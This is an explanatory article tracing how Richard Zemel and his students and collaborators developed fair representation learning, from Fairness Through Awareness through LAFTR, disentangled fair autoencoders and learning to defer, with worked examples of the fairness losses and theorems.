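# Richard Zemel's influence on algorithmic fairness through students and collaborators

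## Where the idea of a fair representation came from

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science that studies how automated decisions about loans, jobs, university places and medical care treat different people and groups. In one approach, fair representation learning, a trusted party re-encodes the data about each person before anyone builds a decision system. The new version keeps useful information but reveals as little as possible about race, sex or age. Every later model uses the re-encoded data.

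Richard Zemel, a machine learning researcher, helped to start this approach. He has been a professor at Columbia University since 2021 and spent the two decades before that at the University of Toronto, according to Columbia Engineering's profile *Richard Zemel*. His influence on fairness comes largely through joint work. Each of the two founding papers has five authors, including the theorists Cynthia Dwork and Toniann Pitassi. Fairness is only one part of his research. His doctoral work was on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input, according to *Dr. Richard Zemel* from CAIAC, the Canadian AI association. Part of that idea appears in the fairness method described below.

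### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

A lender cannot avoid discriminating by race just by deleting race, the sensitive attribute A, from its application data, because other features reveal it. In a segregated city, an address predicts race quite well. American lenders who practised redlining, refusing service to whole neighbourhoods, did not need applicants' race in their data to discriminate. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call features that reveal a sensitive attribute in this way redundant encodings. An encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. The paper cites an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends on Facebook.

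Ignoring group membership can also hurt the group this is meant to protect. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Under a single cut-off for everyone, among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a lender for a loan, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. The groups' base rates of repayment are then 60% and 40%.

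Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate, for instance 50 people from each. Equalized odds, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed, requires equal error rates, so people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must people who would default. If the lender approves 80% of future repayers and 10% of future defaulters in each group, it satisfies equalized odds while approving 52 people from the first group and 38 from the second. Both rules are forms of group fairness because they compare statistics across groups. Individual fairness requires that two applicants who are equally likely to repay have nearly the same chance of a loan, whatever group they belong to.

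These definitions can conflict. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 and 40, which meets equalized odds but breaks demographic parity. Using the credit-score data, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 99.3% of its maximum profit with a race-blind cut-off, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Zemel told RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research institute, that several measures are equally valid and that the field was moving towards "a panel of metrics".

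### Treating similar people similarly

*Fairness Through Awareness*, which appeared in its conference version in 2012, starts from the individual. It needs a similarity metric d, a function that takes two people and returns a number for how different they are with respect to the task at hand. The task matters: as Dwork remarked in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), distinctions that make perfect sense in advertising hair products are illegal in advertising financial ones. A decision procedure M then gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, and M is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

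D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between probability distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the treatment of two people may differ by no more than the people do. With only two outcomes, loan or no loan, D can simply be the difference between the two approval probabilities. If two applicants stand at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%.

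The probabilities are there because yes-or-no answers would make D always 0 or 1. Any two applicants less than 1 apart would then have to get the same answer, and a chain of near neighbours could force one answer on the whole population.

Giving everyone the same odds always satisfies the condition but is no use to a lender. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the procedure that meets the condition with the smallest loss to the lender. This search is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

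The authors had in mind a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report about a tracking network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose the credit card offer each visitor saw. They call the network the data owner and the bank the vendor. The data owner is trusted and applies M, while the vendor pursues its own interest and sees only M's output. Their guarantee still holds whatever the vendor does with that output, because any further processing, even randomized processing, still satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Nobody therefore has to inspect the vendor's models. In their lecture *Approaches to Fair Classification* (2019), Pitassi and Zemel describe the vendor they assumed as "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable".

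The authors also explain why they did not settle for demographic parity. They give cases in which a decision-maker satisfies it and still treats people badly:

- Talented students in a minority group go into engineering, while talented students in the majority go into finance. A recruiter who looks for finance students in both groups can hire at equal rates and still pick the wrong people from the minority.
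- A firm deliberately interviews unqualified minority candidates. The interview rates match, and the poor results then serve as an excuse for discriminating later.
- An advertiser shows an ad to members of a protected group who are likely to want the product and to members of the majority who almost certainly do not. Exposure is equal, but a click now gives away who belongs to the group.

The paper's title comes from the first case. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that "awareness" meant cross-cultural awareness, which requires a classifier to treat a minority student in mathematics as similar to a majority student in finance.

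Individual fairness also has a weakness, which the paper illustrates with loan advertisements. Suppose a protected group makes up a tenth of the population. Nine in ten of its members fall into a low-credit cluster, together with an equal number of other people, and the metric places this cluster far from everyone else. The Lipschitz condition then permits different ads for this cluster and for everyone else. A hostile vendor can show the low-credit cluster an ad designed to drive people away, losing 90% of the protected group but only 10% of its other customers. Dwork and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz condition guarantees near-parity between two groups only when the groups are close under the metric (in the sense of the earthmover distance, the least total movement that turns one group's distribution into the other's). When the groups are far apart, they propose to impose parity anyway,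 keep the similarity condition within each group, and match people across the groups with as little distance as possible. They call this fair affirmative action. The paper therefore found parity insufficient on its own but did not reject it altogether.

All of this assumes that the metric is available, which "Fairness Through Awareness" calls "one of the most challenging aspects" of the framework. The paper envisions a regulator or a civil rights organization proposing a metric publicly and keeping it open to revision, and notes that credit scores already serve as a rough metric in lending. Five years later, Dwork told Quanta Magazine that she did not think people could agree on who is similar to whom, and that she had no idea how to get a good answer from machine learning.

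Others have since partly addressed the difficulty of obtaining a similarity metric. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, replace the full metric with a small random sample of similarity judgements. This gives a weaker guarantee, which protects sufficiently large and identifiable sets of pairs on average rather than every pair. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, recover a metric by asking experts which of two people is more similar to a third. Their method tolerates some wrong answers, but it assumes that the true metric is a weighted straight-line distance and that the experts share it. Olson, Deng and colleagues write that the difficulty of obtaining a metric still keeps individual fairness from being widely adopted.

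### Learning the representation from data

Zemel, Pitassi and Dwork tried a different approach to the problem with Yu Wu and Kevin Swersky at Toronto. In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), which won ICML's Test-of-Time Award in 2023, they set out to learn both the re-encoding and a restricted form of the distance from data. They also wanted a method that could handle new applicants, because the 2011 procedure computed M only for a fixed list of people.

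Their first formulation, according to the Pitassi and Zemel lecture, was a contest: one model produces the representation Z while an opponent tries to guess A from it. Training the two in turns proved unstable. They fell back on something simpler, in which Z is one of a small number K of prototypes. A prototype v_k is a point in the same space as the applicants, a sort of typical person with an income, an age and so on. The encoder, the function that turns a person's original data X into Z, assigns each applicant to the prototypes softly, with probabilities that fall off with distance:

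P(Z = k | x) = exp(−dist(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−dist(x, v_j))

Here "dist" is a geometric distance between lists of features. It is not the publicly agreed, task-specific metric of 2011.

Training adjusts the positions of the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three losses.

The parity loss measures how much the two groups differ in their average probability of being assigned to each prototype. It is the sum of the absolute differences over all prototypes, so it is zero when the two groups' averages match for every prototype.

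The **reconstruction loss** is the squared error between each person's original data and a reconstruction computed as the probability-weighted average of the prototypes. This is the autoencoder part of the method, and it penalizes encodings that discard information.

Each prototype has a number w_k between 0 and 1, its predicted chance of a positive label. A person's prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by the person's probability of being assigned to each prototype. The prediction loss is cross-entropy, which grows steeply as a prediction becomes confidently wrong.

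A small example illustrates the losses. Four people apply for a loan, and the lender knows one feature, a savings score. In group A = 0, the scores are 2 and 3, and both people repaid. In group A = 1, the scores are 1 and 2; the first person defaulted and the second repaid. One prototype is at 1 with w = 0.2, and another is at 3 with w = 0.9. The person at 1 is at distance 0 from the lower prototype and 2 from the upper one. This gives weights of 1 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135, which normalize to probabilities of 0.88 for the lower prototype and 0.12 for the upper. Each person at 2 has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the person at 3 has 0.12 and 0.88.

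Members of group A = 0 therefore map to the upper prototype with an average probability of 0.69, and members of group A = 1 with an average probability of 0.31. The gap is 0.38 at each of the two prototypes, so the parity loss is 0.76. The predicted chances of repayment are 0.28, 0.55 and 0.82 for scores of 1, 2 and 3. They average 0.68 in one group and 0.42 in the other.

Moving both prototypes to 2 and setting both values of w to 0.75, the overall repayment rate, gives everyone the same representation and reduces the parity loss to zero. The table compares the two arrangements, with a weight of 1 on prediction and 0.01 on reconstruction.

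| | Prototypes at 1 and 3 | Both prototypes at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity loss | 0.76 | 0 |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.11 | 2.00 |
| Prediction loss | 1.73 | 2.25 |
| Total with parity weight 0.1 | 1.81 | 2.27 |
| Total with parity weight 1 | 2.49 | 2.27 |

The informative arrangement scores best when the parity weight is small, but a larger weight favors the arrangement that erases every difference. Unlike this example, real data with many features can avoid this trade-off, because the prototypes can spread out along features that predict repayment and differ little between the groups.

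If both groups have the same average probability of being assigned to each prototype, their average predictions are also equal, because each prediction is a weighted sum of those probabilities. To address the engineering-and-finance problem, Zemel and colleagues also learn separate feature weights for each group for the distance measure, so a feature can count for more in one group than in the other.

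They tested the method on three datasets. The German credit data cover 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit, with age as the sensitive attribute. The Adult data record whether each of 45,222 people earns more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The Heritage Health Prize data cover 147,473 patients; the task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital that year, and the sensitive attribute is being over 65. They compared the method with plain logistic regression, a logistic regression with a penalty for bias by Kamishima and colleagues, and a "fair naive Bayes" method by Kamiran and Calders, which changes some training labels until both groups have equal shares of positives.

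Besides accuracy, "Learning Fair Representations" measured discrimination and consistency. Discrimination is the gap between the two groups' average predictions. Consistency compares each person's prediction with those for their nearest neighbours in the original data, and a value close to 1 means that similar people get similar predictions.

On all three datasets, the new method reduced discrimination to very low levels and kept accuracy fairly high. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on the large health dataset. The penalized regression was steadier but did not match the new method overall. This surprised Zemel and his coauthors, because their method never directly minimizes discrimination in the predictions. The new method also had the best consistency on every dataset, which is encouraging for individual fairness, but the consistency measure treats people as similar when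 their raw features are close, a much cruder standard than similarity for the task.

Zemel and his colleagues checked in two ways how well Z hid the sensitive attribute, A. On Adult, each prototype's probability differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. When they trained a predictor to guess A from Z, its accuracy fell well towards 50%, the level of random guessing, though they note that this result is specific to the kind of predictor they used.

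In the last experiment, they tested reuse by training a representation on the Adult dataset to predict income, with age removed from the data, and then using it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower, and discrimination more than 97% lower, than with a predictor trained on the original data. One new task on one dataset is limited evidence, but the main purpose of a representation was to let different vendors reuse it.

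### Demographic parity after the critique

Oddly, three of the people who had explained in 2011 why demographic parity is not enough were enforcing it in 2013, in a paper that repeats the case of the unqualified interviewees. The 2013 method has no separate loss for individual fairness. Only the encoder's smoothness preserves it, by giving people in the same group with similar features similar mixtures of prototypes. This can fail across groups. If each group has its own feature weights, two applicants who are identical except for A may get different representations.

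This is partly because parity has a different effect when it applies to Z. Dwork and colleagues had granted that parity neutralizes redundant encodings, because if both groups produce each output equally often, the output carries no information about the group. A vendor who sees only such a Z cannot pick out the weak candidates of one group for interview, since every prototype contains both groups in their population proportions. The rigged-interview case is therefore a much weaker objection. The group-specific weights partly address the engineering-and-finance case.

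The targeted-advertising problem remains, because parity between two groups implies nothing about subgroups within them. The 2011 paper had already pointed out that parity may therefore fail to hide sensitive information, since an advertiser bound to parity for HIV-positive people could still single out those who have AIDS. Unequal base rates are also a problem. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay a loan, and both groups are assigned to each prototype at equal rates, then in at least one prototype the two groups must repay at different rates, but the vendor will treat everyone in it the same. Zemel and colleagues listed this among their open problems. Their framework could handle a fixed quota other than equality, but they wanted something better than quotas. By 2019 Pitassi and Zemel were teaching that demographic parity is a coarse measure, "not about individuals", and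 may greatly reduce accuracy.

"Learning Fair Representations" was attractive because it claimed that anyone could use a fair representation, once it exists, as a black box to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier" by running the algorithm on the cleaned data. Its proof covers only predictions that are linear in the prototype probabilities. The paper also acknowledges that prototypes describe people rather poorly, and it ends with a call for richer, multi-dimensional representations that would transfer better to new tasks.

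## How students and collaborators turned the idea into a research line

### Comparing whole distributions

Zemel and Swersky were among the first to build the richer representation that they and their co-authors had called for in the 2013 paper. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) replaced prototypes with a neural network that turns each person into a list of 30 or 50 numbers.

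They also pointed out a flaw in the old parity loss, which compares only averages. Suppose the encoder assigns half of the men to a prototype with probability 1 and the other half with probability 0, while it assigns every woman with probability 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the parity loss is zero, but anyone who sees the probabilities can tell the men from the women.

The new encoder produces a mean and a spread for each person and draws Z at random from that range. A decoder then rebuilds the person's data from Z and A. Since the decoder gets A separately, storing A in Z does little to improve the reconstruction. Some of A can still leak into Z when it correlates with the label that Z must predict, so training also includes a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD computes many features of Z (here 500 random cosine waves), averages each one within each group, and takes the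 squared distance between the two lists of averages. With enough features, the distance is zero only if Z has the same distribution in both groups. In the example above, even the square of the probability is enough to distinguish the groups, since it averages 0.5 among the men and 0.25 among the women.

On the Adult data, the 2013 method still had the most accurate predictions and the least discrimination. But a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, could recover A from the 2013 method's representation, and the autoencoder hid A better. On the Heritage Health data, only 15% of patients went to hospital and every method seems to have predicted that nobody would, so accuracy means little.

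### The adversary returns

The 2013 team had abandoned its attempt to train an encoder against an adversary, a model that guesses A from Z. Edwards and Storkey, in Edinburgh, got this approach to work in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), which appeared at the same time as the autoencoder. They trained four neural networks together: an encoder, a decoder, a predictor and an adversary. The training is hard to balance because an adversary that is too good gives the encoder hardly any signal to learn from, and one that is too weak gives it a useless signal.

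Edwards and Storkey's method beat the 2013 method in most comparisons on the Adult data and a dataset of hospital readmissions. They also proved that a classifier's discrimination cannot exceed a limit set by how well classifiers of the same kind can tell the two groups apart. The general adversarial model and an early form of its guarantee therefore come from Edinburgh rather than Toronto.

Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google showed in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) that the adversary's training data determine which definition of fairness the model approaches. Training the adversary on everyone pushes the model towards demographic parity, while training it only on people with a positive label pushes the model towards equal opportunity, which is equalized odds applied only to those people. Even 500 training examples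 for the adversary had a clear effect in most cases, and a sample with equal numbers of men and women worked much better than one that was 67% men, like the full dataset.

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary only the model's prediction, plus the true label when the goal was equalized odds. On the Adult data, this brought the error rates of men and women to within about 1% of each other. However, this approach repairs only one classifier.

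### LAFTR and its guarantee

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, returned to the data owner and the vendors. Pitassi and Zemel were the other two authors. They call their method LAFTR and credit its general design to Edwards and Storkey. It has four parts:

- The encoder f turns a person's data X, and optionally A, into Z.
- The decoder k tries to rebuild X from Z and A.
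- The classifier g predicts the label Y from Z. It plays the part of an indifferent vendor, who wants accuracy and does not care about fairness.
- The adversary h guesses A from Z. It plays the part of a vendor who wants to discriminate.

The combined loss is

L = α · L_C + β · L_Dec + γ · L_Adv

where L_C is the classifier's error, L_Dec is the reconstruction error and L_Adv is the adversary's score. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between accuracy, retained information and fairness. Training alternates. The encoder, decoder and classifier take a step that lowers L, and then the adversary takes a step that raises it.

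What was new was mainly the adversary's score. For demographic parity it is

L_Adv = 1 − (average error in group A = 0) − (average error in group A = 1)

where the error for each person is |h(Z) − A|, the distance between the guess and the truth. A perfect adversary scores 1. An adversary that ignores Z scores 0, whether it flips a coin or always names the same group. Because the score averages within each group first, a small group counts as much as a large one.

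Edwards and Storkey had used cross-entropy over the whole dataset, which can fail when one group is much larger. Madras and colleagues give an example that can be illustrated with 1,000 people, 950 in the majority and 50 in the minority. Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 30 people from the majority and 20 from the minority. The majority still outnumbers the minority among people with Z = 1, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy predicts "majority" every time and appears to have learned nothing. Yet a vendor who turned away everyone with Z = 1 would seriously harm the minority, rejecting 40% of its members but only about 3% of the majority. The group-normalised score detects this disparity because its best adversary predicts "minority" whenever Z = 1 and scores 920/950 + 20/50 − 1, or about 0.37.

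The central theorem states that the best adversary's score is at least as large as the demographic parity gap of every classifier that anyone could build on Z. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Take any classifier on Z. Suppose it approves a share p₀ of group 0 and a smaller share p₁ of group 1. Its demographic parity gap is p₀ − p₁.
2. Turn it into an adversary that guesses "group 0" for everyone the classifier approves and "group 1" for everyone it rejects.
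3. This adversary is right about a share p₀ of group 0 and a share 1 − p₁ of group 1. Its score is p₀ + (1 − p₁) − 1 = p₀ − p₁, exactly the classifier's gap.
4. The best adversary scores at least as high as this one, so no classifier's gap can exceed the best score.

Suppose again that Z is a single bit, and that it equals 1 for 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The best adversary guesses "group 0" when Z = 1 and "group 1" when Z = 0. It is right about 70% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so it scores 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. If a vendor who sees only Z approves everyone or no one, the gap in approval rates is 0. Approving only people with Z = 1 gives rates of 70% and 40%, and approving only people with Z = 0 gives 30% and 60%, so the gap is 0.3 in both cases. The vendor could also approve people with probability q₁ when Z = 1 and q₀ when Z = 0. The gap is then 0.3 times the difference between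 q₁ and q₀, so it never exceeds 0.3.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y, and the score averages the adversary's errors within each of the four combinations of group and label. A similar proof shows that the best score is at least the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

The proof also shows why the adversary should receive Z as input. An adversary that is given only one classifier's predictions can measure that classifier's gap, but not what another vendor could do with the same Z.

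The theorem applies only to the best possible adversary. In practice the adversary is a small neural network, with eight hidden units on the Adult data, and it may miss patterns that a stronger model would find. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a data owner with a weak adversary will underestimate how unfair a hostile vendor can be.

### Ten medical tasks

"Learning Fair Representations" had tested the reuse of its representations on one new task. Madras and colleagues tested reuse on ten new tasks, using Heritage Health records of more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. The training label was whether the patient's Charlson index, which estimates the risk of death over the next several years, was above zero.

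They set the classifier's weight α to zero, which worked better, and kept the decoder. Without the decoder, the adversary would have removed everything unrelated to the Charlson index from the representation Z, including information that other tasks need. They then froze the encoder and trained new classifiers on Z, with no fairness requirement, to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for each of ten common groups of conditions.

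LAFTR gave the fairest predictions on 7 of the 10 tasks and was only slightly less accurate than the other methods. The table averages the equalized-odds gaps that the paper lists for each task. Each gap is the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. The last column shows how often a new model, trained on the finished representation, correctly predicted a patient's age group. Always choosing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time.

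| What the new classifiers used | Average gap over ten tasks | Age group guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.26 | not measured |
| Representation from an ordinary network | 0.24 | 78.7% |
| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.23 | 78.4% |
| Representation from a network whose adversary saw only predictions | 0.25 | 78.6–78.7% |
| LAFTR | 0.16 | 76.1% |

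A network can make fair predictions on its own task while its internal representation, Z, is hardly fairer than the original data. This is good evidence for applying the adversary to Z.

LAFTR did not remove age completely, though. The fresh model still beat the 74% baseline, at 76.1%, and the gap on the worst task was 0.44. The theorem does not guarantee a small gap here, because the adversary trained for equalized odds on the Charlson label, and equal error rates for one label do not imply equal error rates for another. Only the demographic parity bound applies to every task.

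### Choosing the attribute later

LAFTR lets a vendor choose a new task, but the data owner must specify the sensitive attribute before training. Protecting several groups separately may also fail to protect people who belong to more than one of them. For example, a classifier can be fair to women overall but unfair to Black women over 60.

In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019), Creager, Madras and colleagues tried to let users choose which sensitive attributes to protect after training. Swersky, Pitassi and Zemel were again co-authors. Their Flexibly Fair VAE, a variational autoencoder like the one from 2015, splits the representation into a general part and one number for each sensitive attribute. To protect people by sex, a user deletes the number for sex or replaces it with noise, and to protect women over 60, the user deletes the numbers for both sex and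 age. The user does not need to retrain the encoder or know anyone's sex or age, although training does require those labels.

This works only if each number captures its own attribute and nothing else in the representation reveals it. The training objective rewards the model for predicting each attribute from its assigned number, and penalises any statistical dependence between the numbers or between them and the general part. To estimate that dependence, the method shuffles the parts of the representation among different people and trains an adversary to tell real combinations from shuffled ones. If the adversary can't tell them apart, it has detected no dependence between the parts.

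The method did very well on synthetic images of white shapes on a black background. The researchers made shape correlate with horizontal position, then trained a new classifier to predict position without favouring either kind of shape. Removing the shape dimension almost eliminated the demographic parity gap and barely reduced accuracy. The other autoencoders tested reduced the gap by at most about 0.05.

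Creager and colleagues also tested the method on a harder dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with "chubby", "eyeglasses" and "male" as the sensitive attributes. The task was to predict heavy make-up, a label not used to train the encoder. Neither the new method nor an ordinary autoencoder with a stronger noise penalty did better across all three groups and twelve intersections. The new method was more accurate at every level of fairness for men without glasses, but it found no solution with a small demographic parity gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses. Real attributes correlate with one another and with many other features, so it is difficult to isolate each one in a single number. Creager and colleagues concede that no method was reliable across all subgroups in real data, and they handled only demographic parity.

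*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) provided some independent support for the general idea. It reported that, across many models and datasets, representations that better separate the underlying factors tend to give fairer predictions.

### How the approach spread

In its 2023 award citation, ICML credited "Learning Fair Representations" with an "influential role in creating what is now a well established subfield". It praised the paper for introducing group and individual fairness to a wider machine learning community and did not mention the prototypes used in its algorithm. That emphasis seems right, since later papers from Toronto kept the goal but soon replaced the algorithm.

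The methods also entered university teaching. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a set of lecture slides by Creager for a Toronto course, covers LAFTR and the Flexibly Fair VAE. In it, Creager warns that fair predictors can fail under distribution shift, when the population changes. But Creager helped invent both methods, so the slides are weak evidence of wider adoption.

Work by outsiders is better evidence of influence. Madras and colleagues released their code publicly through the Vector Institute in Toronto, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) still includes LAFTR among the methods it compares. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) extended the 2015 autoencoder. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the 2015 design, a variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty, as one component of a larger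 method.

Other recent papers resemble the Flexibly Fair VAE, although similarity does not prove influence. *FairNVT* (2026) separates a sensitive part of an image model's representation and adds noise to it. *FairSplit* (2026) learns which dimensions to move out of the fair part of a representation. It also proves a limit on the demographic parity gap for any number of groups. The limit depends on how many dimensions remain and how strongly they still depend on the sensitive attribute A.

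The 2013 method and LAFTR both needed two groups, so treating age as the sensitive attribute meant splitting patients at a cut-off age. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) removed the cut-off. The method compares the distribution of the representation Z at each age with its distribution in the whole population, using people of nearby ages where data are scarce. A small average difference then limits the unfairness of predictors later trained on Z, provided that the functions used for the comparison are rich enough.

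Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) also used an adversary in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. Tabular foundation models learn from a large collection of tables and then make predictions on a new table without further training, so their users have no training step in which to add a fairness rule. The researchers instead built the rule into the original training. At each step they picked a random column as the sensitive attribute and trained the model to hide it from the adversary. A bank, for example, can later mark gender as sensitive in its own table. On 132 tasks, fairness improved by 32–75% over the strongest ordinary foundation model, while accuracy fell by 2–11%. Two of the researchers work at the company Layer 6 AI, but this is a research model and not a commercial product.

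Some researchers have pursued the same goal without an adversary. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) computes each group's average using random cosine features, much like those in the 2015 autoencoder, and removes the directions in which the averages differ. The method needs only one projection and works on text, images and tables, but its full guarantee assumes that group differences take a particular simple form.

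Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, use the bounds from LAFTR but replace adversarial training, which they consider too unstable, with a method that pushes each group's representation towards the same bell-shaped distribution. They also give up on reuse, arguing that when retraining takes few resources, a separate representation for each task may be more useful than one that transfers. This is reasonable for a hospital or bank that builds its own models, but it does not help a data owner who hands data to vendors with unknown plans, because the owner would have to trust each vendor to retrain fairly.

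## What Zemel's students and Pitassi did next in fairness

Madras and Creager, who led the work on LAFTR and the Flexibly Fair VAE, were both Zemel's doctoral students in Toronto. Madras names him as supervisor on a University of Toronto home page from about 2020, and Creager does so in a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*. By 2023, Zemel had supervised 19 PhD graduates and 8 postdocs across all his fields, according to CAIAC.

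Creager writes in the thesis acknowledgements that Zemel "always encouraged me to be curious and critical" and that Pitassi taught the value of stating technical assumptions clearly at the start of a project. Creager names Swersky as a mentor who made a newcomer feel welcome in a lab that was "both impressive and intimidating", and lists Snell among the lab mates. In 2019 Madras, Creager, Pitassi and Zemel taught a course on privacy and fairness in Kigali, Rwanda.

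Snell and Swersky's best-known paper with Zemel, on prototypical networks (2017), deals with few-shot learning, in which a model must recognize a new category from a handful of labelled examples. It is not about fairness, although its name recalls the prototypes in the 2013 paper.

Creager has been an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo since 2023 and still works on fairness. Snell listed a Princeton affiliation on papers from 2022 and 2023. Zemel's more recent co-authors Thomas Zollo, Zhun Deng and Zara Hall have published under Columbia affiliations, but that alone does not show that they are his students.

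Pitassi, Zemel's peer, finished her doctorate at Toronto in 1992, two years before he did, and Columbia University announced their arrival in its computer science department together. Her main field is computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem inherently requires. Between 2011 and 2023, she and Zemel co-wrote at least nine papers on fairness or on guarantees relevant to it.

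Apart from Creager's remark about assumptions, there is little direct evidence of what Pitassi contributed as a complexity theorist. Her joint papers with Zemel tend to prove results that hold for every possible later user. The 2011 guarantee covers any processing by a vendor, and the LAFTR theorem covers any classifier on Z. But Zemel has also published proofs about fairness-related methods without her, so co-authorship alone doesn't show who contributed what.

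Fair representation learning assumed that a model makes the final decision, that the data owner knows everyone's group during training, and that fairness built in at the start will last. Each of the later papers can be read as dropping one of these assumptions, although the researchers do not present them as a series, and the first is slightly older than LAFTR.

### When a person makes the final decision

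A risk score rarely settles a bail hearing by itself, because a judge reads it and then decides. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model with that second stage in mind. For each case the model either makes a prediction, which stands, or passes the case to an outside decision maker who knows something the model does not. They call this learning to defer. The loss, summed over all cases, is

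L = Σ [(1 − s) · ℓ(Y, M) + s · ℓ(Y, D)]

where Y is the true label, M is the model's prediction, D is the decision maker's prediction, and ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The switch s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it does not. Training can change M and s, but it has to take D as it finds it.

An older method, rejection learning, also lets a model decline to decide, but it applies the same penalty each time, regardless of who decides instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel illustrate the problem with a melanoma detector that performs poorly on non-pigmented melanomas. If the doctor performs even worse on them, the model should decide even when it is uncertain.

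In an invented example, half of the cases are non-pigmented. The model is wrong on 30% of these and the doctor on 40%. On the pigmented half, the model is wrong on 10% and the doctor on 5%. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 per pass, rejection learning passes the non-pigmented cases to the doctor and keeps the rest, so the overall error is 25%. That is worse than the model alone (20%) or the doctor alone (22.5%). Learning to defer passes the pigmented cases instead, which lowers the error to 17.5%. The two methods coincide if the decision maker's expected loss is the same on every case, and the paper proves a version of this.

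To make decisions fairer, the researchers add a penalty for departures from equalized odds in the final decisions, whether the model or the outside decision maker made them. The model can then send fewer cases to a decision maker who treats one group badly.

They tested this on two datasets. COMPAS covers American criminal defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending without discriminating by race. The other was the Heritage Health data, with age as the sensitive attribute. Records of real human decisions were hard to get, so they trained classifiers to play the decision maker and gave them extra information. There were three kinds:

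- An accurate decision maker who ignored fairness. On COMPAS its error rate was 24%, against 29% for an ordinary model.
- A highly biased one, which they produced by reversing the sign of the fairness penalty in training.
- An inconsistent one. They flipped its predictions with 30% probability for younger defendants in COMPAS and for men in the health data.

With the first two decision makers, learning to defer balanced accuracy and fairness better than rejection learning did. When the decision maker was biased, the model passed along cases from the two groups at different rates to offset the bias. The inconsistent decision maker was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two outperformed either alone because the model had learned to pass along more of the cases on which the decision maker was reliable.

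These results are encouraging, but the simulation's conditions were fairly favorable. On COMPAS, the extra information was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which reveals the correct prediction for everyone who had. The simulated decision maker also never reacts to the model, whereas a judge who receives only selected cases might start to judge them differently.

Madras, Creager, Pitassi and Zemel addressed other simplifications in two papers, according to the University of Toronto page. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2019) uses causal inference and generative models to learn from historically biased data. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses causal graphs to study how unfairness develops over the long term.

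### When nobody has recorded the groups

LAFTR and related methods all need the sensitive attribute during training. Often nobody has collected it, the law or privacy concerns prevent collecting it, or people disagree about how to define it. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) instead looked for the relevant groups in the data.

The method builds on invariant learning, which trains a model across several "environments", such as hospitals or demographic groups. The model should rely only on features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere. Formally, for any representation value h and any two environments e₁ and e₂,

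E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₁] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₂]

where Φ is the learned representation. In lending terms, applicants with the same score should repay equally often in every group. Fairness researchers call this group sufficiency. It is a different goal from demographic parity or equalized odds, so environment inference changes the definition of fairness as well as the data it needs.

Ordinary invariant learning requires someone to label the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel replace those labels in two steps:

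1. Train an ordinary classifier and freeze it. Then search for the division of the training data into two environments that violates the equation as badly as possible for this classifier.
2. Train a new model from scratch, using an invariant learning method on the two inferred environments.

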